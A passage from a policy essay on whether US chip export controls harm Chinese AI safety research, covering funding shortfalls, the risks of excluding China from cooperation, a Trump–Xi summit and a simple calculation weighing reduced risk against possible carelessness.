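The evidence points to causes other than chip scarcity for the weaknesses in Chinese safety research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes a lack of money and independent institutions, which more Nvidia chips wouldn't fix. Chinese safety research has also grown while the export controls were in force, and several of the companies' recent safety steps came in the same weeks as the new restrictions. Those companies may have been responding to stronger models or pressure from officials, so this doesn't show that scarcity makes developers safer, but it does make it less likely that scarcity is doing great harm to their safety work.

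Sheehan points out that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with limited compute, and that future advances in safety and testing might come from them. If exclusion cuts off contact between the two countries' researchers, American developers could miss out on those advances.

Exclusion could also make Chinese officials distrust warnings from the countries that impose it. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Anthropic argues instead that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen was an early test of that claim. Thorbecke reports that China's official account gave the AI talks one line, while Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint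 guardrails" but offered no details. The meeting produced little despite a growing American lead, though one summit can't settle the question.

Exclusion can reduce the risk from China even if scarcity makes Chinese developers somewhat more careless. If exclusion would cut that risk by 30% with China's precautions unchanged, carelessness would have to raise the remaining risk by about 43% to cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Hurried testing alone probably wouldn't raise it that much, but a shift towards publishing dangerous models might, because the number of copies would then no longer depend on how many chips China has.
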